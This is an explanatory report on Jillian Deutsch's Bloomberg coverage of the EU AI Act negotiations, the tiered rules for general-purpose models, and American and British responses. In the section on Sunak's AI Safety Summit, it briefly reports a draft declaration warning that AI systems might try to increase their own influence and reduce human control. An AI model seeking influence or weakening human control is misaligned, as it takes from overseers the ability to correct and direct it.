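# Jillian Deutsch's reporting on the EU AI Act and technology regulation

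## Jillian Deutsch's career and the laws she covered

Jillian Deutsch is a journalist who covered technology from Brussels for Bloomberg News from October 2021 until 2024. Her best-documented work on artificial intelligence covers the negotiation of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, which came into force in August 2024. The Act was the first AI law of such breadth in any major economy. It binds companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, so its wording also mattered to developers outside the EU, including those in California.

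Deutsch's reporting matters to people interested in AI governance mainly as a record of how the Act was negotiated. Negotiators settled its rules for the most capable models in closed meetings, and news stories written at the time, including a number that Deutsch wrote or co-wrote, are among the few public sources on who asked for what. She has published few opinions of her own, so the things to examine are the positions she reported and how well her accounts match the adopted law.

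### From health news to technology

Deutsch graduated from the University of Missouri. According to *Bloomberg taps Deutsch as technology reporter* (Ahmed, 2021), her early jobs were at USA Today, the video news company Newsy and the Columbia Missourian. She also interned at Worldcrunch and The Buffalo News. She then spent four years at Politico Europe, which covers EU politics, first as a web producer and later as a reporter covering health rather than technology policy.

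Bloomberg hired her as a technology correspondent in its Brussels bureau in October 2021. The AI Act had been proposed more than five months earlier, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, about ten months earlier. She started too late to cover the writing of the first drafts, but she was on the beat for the later stages, when elected politicians and national governments rewrote those drafts and negotiated the result.

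Talking Biz News, a trade site that tracks the moves of business journalists, announced her switch to covering European telecom and chip companies in an undated notice. It probably appeared in late January or the first days of February 2024, some weeks after negotiators reached their December 2023 deal on the AI Act and before the final votes on it. The site numbers its notices, and hers, number 168072, comes shortly after number 168048, Roush's *Bloomberg hires Davis to cover money and power*, dated 26 January 2024, and well before number 168296, Roush's *Bloomberg's Berthelot moves to European media beat*, dated 5 February. The notice also mentioned a planned move to London later that year.

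Deutsch still did some reporting on regulation after she changed beats. Fortune reprints some Bloomberg stories, and its *Jillian Deutsch* page lists eleven with her by-line, from 7 March 2023 to 29 July 2024. Four of the five published after the switch are about telecom companies or networks: Vodafone, Deutsche Telekom, Nokia and an attack on French broadband lines during the Olympics. The fifth, written with Samuel Stolton in July 2024, is about the EU's case against X. The page listed nothing later as of November 2026, but Fortune reprints only a selection of Bloomberg's stories, so this is weak evidence about what she did next. Her current job is unconfirmed.

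Deutsch's Brussels beat included more than AI. She and Ian King reported in March 2023 that Intel wanted about $5 billion more in German subsidies for a chip factory, and in December she covered a deal on the employment status of gig workers. Telecom operators were also lobbying Brussels in those years for "network fees", which large internet companies would pay to the operators that carry their traffic. That dispute involved both her old beat and her new one.

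### How an EU law is made

The Commission, the EU's executive, writes the first draft of nearly all EU laws. The Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where the 27 national governments sit, then amend the draft separately. Both must approve the same final text.

In Parliament, one or more members, called rapporteurs, lead the work in committee and steer amendments towards a vote of the whole chamber. In the Council, national officials go through the draft line by line, ambassadors take up what the officials cannot resolve, and ministers give formal approval. Most laws, including the AI Act, need a "qualified majority" in the Council, meaning at least 15 of the 27 governments, together representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more governments representing over 35% of the population can block a text. An abstention counts towards neither threshold for approval,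 so it has the same effect as a vote against. A few large countries acting together can therefore threaten a law's passage.

The EU's treaties provide for up to three formal readings, but the institutions usually skip most of that process and settle the text in trilogues, which are closed-door talks between small teams from the Commission, Parliament and Council. The rapporteurs speak for Parliament. The government holding the Council's rotating six-month presidency speaks for all 27 member states and must keep asking the others for permission to make concessions. The Commission is supposed to mediate, though it also has its own proposal to defend. Between the political meetings, which can run through the night, staff work on a four-column table showing the Commission's proposal, Parliament's version, the Council's version and the emerging compromise.

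The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Council settled its position in December 2022, and Parliament did so in June 2023. Trilogues ran through the second half of 2023 and ended with a deal in December. Parliament approved the text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Council followed in May.

Those last votes are not always a formality, as the gig-work deal that Deutsch covered shows. Fortune ran her story of 13 December 2023 under a headline stating that Uber, Deliveroo and similar companies "will have to treat 5.5m gig workers as employees". The figure was the Commission's estimate of how many people such platforms might be wrongly treating as self-employed, and the deal would have created a presumption of employment that companies could contest. Nine days later, the deal failed to win a qualified majority among the governments. Negotiators went back to work, and the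 version that became law in October 2024 left each country to decide which facts trigger the presumption. Deutsch had reported a real agreement, but it was only between negotiating teams and could not guarantee the outcome in the headline.

### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act's basic design comes from EU product-safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and lifts. A company must show that its product meets certain requirements before selling it, and products that could do more harm face stricter requirements.

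The Act bans the highest-risk uses outright. These include scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately, and inferring the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live face recognition in public places only for a short list of purposes.

Most of the Act's paperwork applies to "high-risk" systems, the category below banned ones. Some are safety components of products that the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Others are used in areas the Act lists, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, border control and the courts. The developer of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, check the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, and design it so that a person can oversee it and step in. Some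 other systems have lighter requirements. Chatbot users must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes need a label. Most other software, such as spam filters, faces no new obligations. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

This scheme assumes that somebody knows what a system is for, so it doesn't suit a large model such as GPT-4, which people can adapt to thousands of tasks. The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate chapter for such models, but the adopted law has one. It calls them general-purpose AI models (the usual term in the 2023 debate was "foundation models") and requires their developers to document them, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of freely available open-source models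 are exempt from some of these duties.

Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations in total. Its developer must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce any risks found. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Companies can sign a voluntary code of practice to show how they comply.

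A new AI Office inside the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rest. Fines for a banned use can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher; for developers of general-purpose models, the ceiling is €15 million or 3%. The text adopted in 2024 set start dates of February 2025 for the bans, August 2025 for the rules on general-purpose models and August 2026 for most high-risk duties.

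### What the Digital Services Act requires

The DSA, which became law in October 2022, regulates how online platforms handle illegal content and wider risks once their services are in use. Other EU laws and each country's own laws, not the DSA, define what is illegal, so a post can be unlawful in Germany but lawful in Ireland.

The DSA adds procedural rules. A platform must give people a way to report illegal content and must act on the reports. When it removes a post or suspends an account, it must give the user a reason and a chance to appeal. It may not target advertising at children based on their personal data, or at anyone based on sensitive data such as religion or sexual orientation. The law also rules out any general obligation to monitor what users post.

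The heaviest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly a tenth of its population. Each year these companies must assess how their services, including the algorithms that choose what people see, might spread illegal content or harm elections, public health, children or fundamental rights. They must also reduce those risks, undergo an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data. The Commission directly supervises their compliance with these duties and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. Much depends on its judgement, because a duty to reduce risks is far less specific than an order to remove a post.

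### Leaked documents and unnamed officials

Outsiders can follow the early stages of an EU law fairly well. The Commission publishes its proposal, Parliament votes on amendments in public, and the Council normally releases its negotiating position. But the decisive trades start in the trilogues, which are not broadcast and have no published minutes.

EU law lets anyone request documents from the institutions, but the process is slow. The institutions have 15 working days to answer and can extend that deadline. In 2015 Emilio De Capitani, a former Parliament official, asked for the four-column tables from ongoing talks, and Parliament withheld the compromise column in two of them. The EU's General Court ruled for him in March 2018, finding that Parliament could not treat that column as confidential by default and had to show a specific harm from releasing it. By then the law he had asked about,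 on the police agency Europol, was nearly two years old.

A reporter on deadline therefore depends on people in the room, or people they have briefed. Few of them can speak openly, because a diplomat quoted by name on another government's concessions would not hear about the next ones. Reporters therefore use stock phrases such as "people familiar with the matter" and "a document seen by Bloomberg". In Brussels, an "EU diplomat" usually works for a national government and an "EU official" for one of the EU institutions, so readers can tell roughly whose view they are getting.

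Sources also have reasons to talk. A delegation that is losing an argument may leak a draft so that companies or other governments raise the alarm, and one that is winning may want the point to look settled. These motives affect which pages the reporter receives and when, even though they don't make the document false. Readers usually aren't told why it was leaked.

Readers can check parts of such a story later. If it quotes a draft, they can look at the published law to see whether the wording survived, and other outlets may have the same document. The AI Act provided an unusually good test of this kind of reporting. Negotiators announced their deal in December 2023 without a finished text, and for about six weeks the public had only press releases, briefings and news reports to go on. On 22 January 2024, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi posted a leaked four-column table of nearly 900 pages,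 and Laura Caroli, a parliamentary adviser, shared a shorter consolidated version the same day. Anyone could then compare the December coverage with the Act's text.

Comparing a report with the final law can't always show whether the report was accurate. If a reported clause is missing from the law, the reporter may have been wrong or negotiators may have dropped it later, and the published text alone doesn't show which. Claims about intentions, such as that a government "was prepared to accept" a compromise, are even harder to check because the law doesn't record them, and the official who described them may have been guessing or bluffing. Some leaked papers also have no later official version. One example is the US State Department analysis of the AI Act that Bloomberg obtained in 2023. Readers can compare its predictions with events but have to trust Bloomberg's account of its contents.

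## The 2023 dispute over rules for powerful AI models

When the trilogues opened in June 2023, Parliament and the Council disagreed about whether the AI Act should regulate models such as GPT-4 directly or only the products that companies build with them. The Council had settled its position on 6 December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It wanted to extend some high-risk rules to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses, and to leave the details to later legislation. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the December 2023 deal, points out that a developer could have escaped those rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

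Parliament voted after ChatGPT had become a mass product, and its text placed duties on the developer of every foundation model. Developers would have had to find and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, involve independent experts, and document any risk they could not remove. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that output came from AI, design the model not to produce illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. Members of Parliament cited the models' "growing importance to many downstream applications and systems", according to Pinsent Masons' *MEPs' EU AI Act proposals focus on 'foundation models'*. The argument for these duties is that developers can fix problems that companies using their models can't. A small company that builds a hiring tool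 on GPT-4 can't inspect the training data or retrain the model, so a rule that binds only the small company may leave a bias in the model uncorrected.

The French and German governments wanted the law to keep its focus on how AI is used. "We need to regulate the applications and not the technology", Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, told Reuters, as quoted in The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation*. Each government also had a company to protect. France had Mistral AI in Paris and Germany had Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, two of the few European firms building their own large models. President Macron lobbied openly for exemptions for open-source developers such as Mistral, according to *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024).

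The worry has a good economic basis. Compliance costs weigh more on a start-up than on Google, so uniform duties could entrench the leading companies. *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence*, published by the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, makes this argument about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Bruegel proposed lighter duties for the less important models, which supports dividing models into tiers rather than leaving them all out of the law.

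### The tiered plans of October 2023

By early October, negotiators were moving towards tiered rules. Bloomberg's *Biggest AI Systems Poised for Stricter Set of EU Rules* (6 October 2023) cited unnamed people who said that the three institutions had backed extra constraints on the largest systems, while trying not to overburden start-ups. The agreement was preliminary, and nobody had yet written a draft of it.

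Bloomberg published the details on 18 October. According to InCyber, a cybersecurity news site, the plan had three tiers:

- All foundation models would meet transparency requirements, including on how developers trained them.
- Models that took a great deal of computing power to train would also face outside testing before release and regular audits afterwards.
- Systems with more than 45 million users or 10,000 business customers in the EU would need risk assessments and measures to reduce the risks.

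Techzine's *AI Act takes shape* adds that the computing threshold was still undecided and that the EU could apply the stricter rules to other systems regardless of how many users they had.

Neither October story has a confirmed link to Deutsch. A reprint of the first carries only the by-line "Bloomberg News", and the two summaries of the second name no reporter. Both are part of Bloomberg's coverage of the talks, and other documents support the second. In a note dated 17 October, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the Council of the EU told governments that negotiators would discuss possible compromises on foundation models at the 24 October trilogue. On the day of the trilogue, an industry statement criticised a Spanish presidency paper with the same three tiers.

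Consumer groups thought the plan was too lenient. On 23 October, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) warned in *EU risks under-regulating generative AI* (2023) that the institutions might adopt a "weak and unclear approach". According to Tech Policy Press' *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk*, after the meeting the next day a tiered deal looked likely and Parliament gave up on uniform rules for all foundation models.

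### What companies wanted, and the replies

Aleph Alpha and two other AI companies joined the European AI Forum's industry statement, *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023). The signatories accepted tiers in principle but opposed using computing power to separate them, because they saw no correlation between the operations used in training and what a model can do. They also complained that the bottom tier's documentation duties were vague and would raise costs.

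Their own plan was fairly demanding. It would require all developers to document their models and test them internally. Developers who published a model and its risk documentation would have no further obligations, while those with closed models would also face outside testing before release and independent audits after it. At least on paper, Aleph Alpha accepted more binding law than the German government called for a few weeks later.

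Google made a fuller case against thresholds in *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI*, an October 2023 paper published by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory. Google argued that a computation threshold would treat two models alike if they used the same number of operations, even if only one developer checked its data for bias and kept testing the model for safety. It added that better methods were producing strong results from less computation, and cited Meta's LLaMA and Mistral 7B as small models that performed surprisingly well. It also objected to thresholds based on user numbers, because a developer learns these only after release and a few users in a critical sector could do more damage than millions making trivial requests.

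Google wanted regulators to judge models by test results rather than by how they were built. It proposed that a voluntary code define the tests and that binding rules apply only to high-risk uses. It already held the latter position in summer 2022, when it told EU commissioners' offices that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk", TIME reported.

Critics had a point that computing power is a poor measure of risk, but a developer can estimate a model's training compute before release, which makes it a usable first filter. Google conceded that the tests it preferred were "not commonly established or defined", so its plan would have delayed the decision about which models to cover. Google was also one of the few companies likely to fall in the top tier.

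Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models collected the competing positions in the last weeks of the talks. DigitalEurope, a trade association whose members include model developers, opposed two tiers of rules, while the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, wanted requirements on foundation models. This split within industry weakens the claim that duties on models would hurt European business, since far more European companies buy models than build them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio said that exempting the models "goes completely against the European values of protecting the public". The Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Future of Life Institute also argued for requirements. Kersti Kaljulaid, a former president of Estonia, defended tiers, arguing that they would let challengers to the big companies grow without onerous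 restrictions.

Stanford proposed public disclosure for all models, plus audits, adversarial testing and incident reports for those with a large effect on society. It preferred to measure that effect by figures such as the number of paying customers or applications built on a model, which are close to the user counts that Google rejected. It also roughly estimated the cost of the disclosures, rating 13 of 16 items in its basic transparency report as "minimal cost" and three as "some cost": data sources, the data summary, and risks and their mitigations. The estimates omit legal costs, a real gap because a developer that names its data sources may invite copyright claims. Stanford acknowledged that the data sources item might need legal review.

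### The joint paper and the November drafts

Spain, which held the Council presidency, circulated a draft based on tiers on 5 November. France and Germany rejected it, and on 18 November they and Italy circulated a joint paper calling for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law, as Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* reported. Developers would publish "model cards" describing what a model can do and where it fails. According to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for 'mandatory self-regulation' for foundation models* (2023), there would be no penalties at first, but a sanctions system could follow if companies broke the code.

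The three countries have about 47% of the EU's population. Under the Council's voting rules they needed only one more government to block the whole Act, so Spain could not simply outvote them.

Spain's answer appears in a second Council note, also titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) and dated 28 November. It kept duties in the law but described them as "very limited", and let companies show compliance through codes of practice. Its thresholds for systemic risk were more than 10^26 operations in training or at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Spain also asked the other governments whether they could accept an exemption for open-source models.

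A further draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems*, dates from 6 December, when the last trilogue began. It lowered the computing threshold tenfold, to 10^25, and made business users one of several factors for the Commission to consider. The November draft had required standardised evaluation of all developers, but this one required it only for models with systemic risk. It also required developers of those models to carry out adversarial testing and report energy use. By reducing the duties of smaller developers and adding to those of the largest, the draft partly met the French and German complaint, though not their demand to keep the duties out of the law.

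### The December talks

Deutsch's bylined stories on the negotiation begin here. On Thursday 7 December, Deutsch (2023) reported in *EU bureaucrats tangle late into the night* that the talks had run through the night and that delegates had agreed on controls for generative AI. She cited unnamed people familiar with the discussions. Biometric surveillance was still unresolved, and technical details would need follow-up meetings. She also named the French and German objections as a key sticking point.

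The agreement she described held. The first session lasted nearly 24 hours, and some negotiators dozed off in the hall while others argued about facial scanning. They broke off on Thursday, met again on Friday and reached a deal that night. Deutsch (2023), in *European regulators agree to landmark regulation of AI tools like ChatGPT*, put the total at more than 33 hours. She noted that governments and Parliament still had to approve the text and that civil servants would settle some details. Her caution proved useful because the finished law differed from some early accounts.

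Live facial scanning, which lets police compare the faces of passersby in public places with a watch list, was the hardest point, according to her story. Parliament had voted for a complete ban, on the view that people cannot move freely in public if cameras can identify them. Many governments wanted exemptions for national security and law enforcement, where finding a suspect quickly may prevent an attack. Thierry Breton, the EU's internal market commissioner, told reporters that the deal allowed live scanning with safeguards.

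The adopted Act matches this in substance, though it is written as a ban on police use in public places, followed by exceptions. Police may scan to search for missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction or trafficking, to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. A judge or an independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. In an emergency, police may start first and request approval within 24 hours. Police may use these exceptions only in countries that have passed a law permitting the practice, so a government can keep a total ban. Deutsch also reported a ban on biometric systems that sort people by traits such as race, religion or sexual orientation, and the final law includes it, with an exception for some police work.

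### The 9 December explainer and the adopted law

The day after the deal, Deutsch (2023) described the rules for general-purpose models in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, based on an EU document that Bloomberg had obtained. The article appeared more than six weeks before the full text leaked, and readers can check it more closely than any of her other stories.

Much of Deutsch's list matches Articles 51 to 55 of the adopted Act, including the basic duties on documentation, copyright and training data, and most of the extra duties for models with systemic risk. Two other items, an acceptable-use policy and a description of the system's architecture, are part of the documentation that Annex XI requires rather than separate duties.

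Deutsch overstated the open-source exemption. She wrote that the basic transparency requirements applied to all developers "unless they're provided free and open-source". Under Article 53, developers of such models don't have to provide technical documentation or information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of training data, as *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) also sets out. The 6 December draft already required the data summary from open-source developers and put the copyright duty in square brackets, which usually means negotiators haven't settled a point. Bloomberg may have had a different version. She correctly wrote that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

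The rules on energy seem to have changed after the draft. Deutsch listed reporting of energy consumption among the extra duties for systemic-risk models, as did the 6 December text, but Article 55 of the adopted Act does not include it. Energy use is now part of the technical documentation required under Annex XI for general-purpose models of every size, except exempt open-source ones. Regulators can see this documentation on request. The explainer also mentioned a duty to meet energy-efficiency standards if any were developed. The Act requires the Commission to request such standards but doesn't oblige developers to follow them.

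Deutsch correctly described the figure of 10,000 business users as one of several factors the Commission could use to designate a model, as Annex XIII of the Act does. The figure's role had changed within the previous two weeks, since the November draft had made it a threshold for systemic risk. Under the Act, a model that reaches the figure is presumed to have a large effect on the EU market, which the Commission weighs alongside the model's size, training data, abilities and other factors.

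Deutsch slightly misdescribed the code for developers of systemic-risk models. She wrote on 8 December that they would "need to sign onto a voluntary code of conduct", and the next day that they "should" sign. Under the Act, these developers and those of other general-purpose models may choose whether to sign. She correctly explained that a company that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in another way. In the Act, the document is a "code of practice", while "code of conduct" refers to voluntary commitments on other AI systems.

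### The compute threshold

The clearest error in the explainer is in the threshold that decides which models face the strictest rules. Deutsch gave it as more than 10 trillion trillion (10^25) operations "per second", which is a measure of a computer's speed. The number is right, but Article 51 applies it to the total computation used to train a model.

Training compute is the speed of the computers multiplied by the time they run. A cluster performing 10^19 operations a second reaches the threshold of 10^25 operations in a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. A cluster half as fast takes about 23 days, and the law treats the two models the same. A rule based on speed would let a developer avoid it by training more slowly. Read literally, the explainer's threshold of 10^25 operations a second would have covered no models, because no computer came anywhere near that speed.

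Bloomberg's copy of the story, *Here's How the EU Will Regulate Advanced AI Models Like ChatGPT*, has the same wording. Others made the mistake that autumn, including the European AI Forum and Techzine. The abbreviations are easy to confuse, since "FLOPs" can mean a number of floating-point operations and "FLOPS" the number per second. The 6 December draft used the word "cumulative".

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risks. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) describes the threshold as the most concrete of several routes into the systemic-risk category. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, negotiators had discussed figures from 10^21 to 10^26, and any fixed number is likely to become less useful as smaller models improve. The Commission can amend the threshold for that reason.

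Deutsch cited experts who believed that GPT-4 was the only model then above the training-compute threshold. This was an estimate, because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. Other models soon passed the threshold, and *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) counts GPT-4 "and similar models" as covered by the rules.

### Whether Mistral would escape the rules

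The explainer ends with a statement from Carme Artigas, the Spanish secretary of state who had led the talks for the Council. She said Mistral would probably not have to meet the controls on general-purpose AI for now because it was still in the research and development phase. Deutsch attributed the claim to Artigas and did not endorse it.

The reason Artigas gave does not fit the law well. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026) explains that the Act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping, but only before they go on the market. The exclusion depends on each model's status, not on the company's age. Mistral had released Mistral 7B in September 2023, before Google cited it in October, and on the day of the deal it posted a second model, Mixtral 8x7B, for anyone to download. Both were open-source, so the partial exemption would have covered them, but Mistral would still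 have had to provide a copyright policy and a training-data summary.

"For now" was correct for the simpler reason that the rules for general-purpose models did not apply to anyone until 2 August 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. Models already on the market by then had two more years to comply. OpenAI had the same grace period. By August 2025, Mistral was selling its models commercially and had signed the code of practice.

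## American and British positions, and the later pressure on the AI Act

American companies built most of the models that the EU's new rules would cover, so the US government had a direct interest in the talks. Bloomberg reported that US officials disagreed about how to respond and that the State Department later sent objections to Brussels.

### The split in the Biden administration

On 31 May 2023, Bloomberg reported that Biden administration officials were divided over the EU's plans for generative AI, citing unnamed people involved in the discussions. Deutsch appears to have written the story with Anna Edgerton, a Bloomberg colleague, although the copies on other sites omit the by-line. Some White House and Commerce Department officials supported strong EU measures for products such as ChatGPT, according to the opening paragraphs in OODA Loop's *ChatGPT’s Riskiness Splits Biden Administration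 on EU’s AI Rules*. National security officials and some people in the State Department thought that regulating such a new technology aggressively would put the US at a competitive disadvantage.

American and European officials met that week in Luleå, Sweden, at the Trade and Technology Council, a forum for coordinating policy. Because of the split, the US had no coherent response to the EU's plan. National Security Council spokesman Adam Hodge told Bloomberg that the administration was working towards a "cohesive and comprehensive approach".

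Official accounts of the meeting gave little sign of this. The two sides issued a joint statement reaffirming their commitment to a "risk-based approach", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Officials also promised a draft code of conduct for AI within weeks, Bermingham reported in the South China Morning Post. Both sides could support a risk-based approach because the phrase doesn't specify whether the law should address risk in the model itself or in how people use it.

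In *ChatGPT Risks Divide Biden Administration Over EU's AI Rules*, the forum user highplainsdem (2023) reposted a passage on why the EU's decision "arguably matters more than the debate in Washington". According to the passage, Congress was unlikely to pass binding rules, so the EU would be the first to dictate how Microsoft and Google developed their models.

### The State Department's objections

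By October 2023, the State Department had put its concerns in writing. Peter Martin, Deutsch and Edgerton reported on the documents for Bloomberg on 6 October, as BSA (2023), a software trade group, confirms. The Borneo Bulletin reprinted the story without a byline as *EU’s AI policy will only benefit ‘Big Tech’, US warns*. That headline is stronger than the story, in which officials warned that the law would favour companies able to afford compliance and hurt smaller ones.

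The documents, which American officials had shared with their European counterparts in the preceding weeks, included line-by-line edits of some provisions. They dealt mostly with Parliament's version of the Act, so some of the criticism doesn't apply to the law that negotiators agreed in December. One unnamed person told Bloomberg that the US had offered the comments in a spirit of cooperation and that some EU governments shared the concerns. Bloomberg also reported that Secretary of State Antony Blinken had objected to several of Parliament's proposals when he met Commission officials in Sweden in May. This report fits the earlier account of the split, but both come from the same news organisation.

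American officials complained that some of Parliament's rules used terms that were "vague or undefined". The EU's best answer is that a law on fast-moving technology has to use general terms, which regulators can explain in guidance that is easier to update. The Commission has since issued guidelines under which a model counts as general-purpose if its developer trained it with more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language (*General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). But the guidelines came out on 18 July 2025, only 15 days before the rules applied. Robert Spano, a lawyer at Gibson Dunn, told Fortune (2024) to expect "a lot of disputes as to what the regulation requires", probably for a decade.

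The EU can answer concerns about costs by pointing to the tiers in the final law, which keep the heaviest duties for the most capable models. Fortune concluded that the Act fully bound the biggest technology companies while likely giving European start-ups years to grow before they faced the same rules. This is a good answer to the criticism of Parliament's uniform duties, but it is weaker for a small company that trains a very large model, because the threshold for the heaviest duties is based on computation rather than revenue or staff. The Commission is reviewing that threshold.

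The State Department also predicted that the rules would dampen productivity, discourage investment in AI research and push jobs to other markets. It reasoned that training large language models is already expensive, so extra costs would make European companies less competitive. The European Commission replies in *AI Act* that people and businesses will use more AI if they can trust it, so the Act and related programmes will strengthen investment. Both predictions are plausible, since a hospital may be more willing to buy from a supplier with documented tests, and an investor may prefer a country where the supplier doesn't need them.

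### Regulating models or their uses

The biggest disagreement was over what to regulate. The US wanted rules about the risks of particular uses, and objected that Parliament had focused on how companies develop models. The French and German governments made a similar case that autumn. This view has some merit, because the same model can write a poem or screen job applicants, and only the second use can keep someone from getting a job. The Commission's original draft had followed this approach, as had a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023.

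The argument for regulating models as well as their uses is that some risks aren't tied to a single use. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, warned that rigid risk classes could fail to reduce the risks of foundation models that can do many different tasks. For instance, if a model can help someone attack computer networks, every product built on it has that ability.

American policy soon moved some way towards this view. On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report safety test results to the government for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This requirement was much narrower than the EU's rules, but it applied to models regardless of their use. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

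### Sunak and "catastrophic harm"

The British government took the dangers of advanced models seriously but did not want to legislate quickly. In October 2023, it was preparing to host the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI* that Sunak wanted countries to sign a statement that AI could cause "catastrophic harm". They had seen a draft dated 16 October, which officials hoped to finish by 25 October.

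The draft singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology and included a warning that AI systems might try to increase their own influence and reduce human control. Other documents showed that the Commission wanted an international process for work on the safety of the most advanced models, and that it wanted any agreement to fit EU legislation.

Twenty-eight countries and the EU adopted the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November. It kept the draft's main phrase but changed "significant, even catastrophic, harm" to "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Other edits softened the text. The declaration attributed the harm to the models' "most significant capabilities" instead of their "most dangerous" ones. It also dropped the passage about AI systems seeking influence and referred more mildly to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration accepted that countries'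 approaches might differ according to their legal frameworks, which left the EU free to keep its law without committing anyone else to it.

Milligan and Deutsch also reported two British proposals. The first was for an expert panel to summarise research on AI safety every year. This became the International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, which published its first full edition in January 2025. The second was for follow-up meetings every six months. Seoul hosted the first of these in May 2024, but the next, in Paris, took place nine months later.

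Sunak's position had an obvious tension, since the declaration warned of catastrophe but bound no company to do anything. He answered that governments should understand the technology before they regulate it, according to Quartz's *UK PM Sunak warns against rush to regulate AI* (2023). That is a reasonable argument for testing models and funding research, but a government that waits for full understanding may have no powers when it needs them. Experts quoted in Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* wanted more attention to harms that AI was already causing. The declaration did mention bias, privacy and human rights, as well as the risks of the most advanced models.

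The US also signed the declaration, but it and the EU have since come to agree on less. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax", while the EU has backed a Finnish and Norwegian initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety.

### The 2025 code of practice

Deutsch had moved to the telecom and chip beat by the time the EU began implementing the Act. No known story by her covers the code of practice, the later amendments or enforcement, which other reporters covered.

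Experts appointed by the Commission spent the winter of 2024–25 drafting the voluntary code for general-purpose models. In April 2025, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several national governments to object. According to PYMNTS's *Trump Administration Pushes EU to Delay AI Regulations* (2025), which summarised a Bloomberg report, the Mission called the draft too onerous and asked the EU to pause the Act until it had dealt with American objections. The Mission also offered to send technical experts. Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, had already called the draft "unworkable and infeasible", and Alphabet had criticised its provisions on copyright and independent testing.

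Some of the Act's negotiators thought the draft was too weak. In March, they wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, to complain that it would let developers ignore risks such as election misinformation and large-scale discrimination. Nusca's *Will European lawmakers give in to Trump’s AI pressure?* quotes Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, as saying it would be "very naïve" to expect concessions to satisfy the Trump administration.

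The Commission went ahead and published the code on 10 July 2025, and the rules for general-purpose models applied from 2 August as planned. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which covers only models with systemic risk. Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that about 26 companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. Meta refused, claiming that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong" path.

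As of September 2026, the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show in other ways that it met the rules on transparency and copyright. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek were not on the list.

Whether signing was a free choice is debatable. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The American government accused the Commission of forcing US companies to sign. But companies can comply without signing, and Meta's refusal did not shut it out of the EU. Meta later signed part of a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, so it did not object to all such codes on principle.

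### Delay and amendment

Companies had more success in delaying the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, as part of the Digital Omnibus package, after what the law firm Slaughter and May called "intense lobbying". One reason was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* (Caroli, 2026) explains that the proposal also belonged to a wider drive to make Europe more competitive, which drew on a report by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister. American pressure was therefore only one possible influence.

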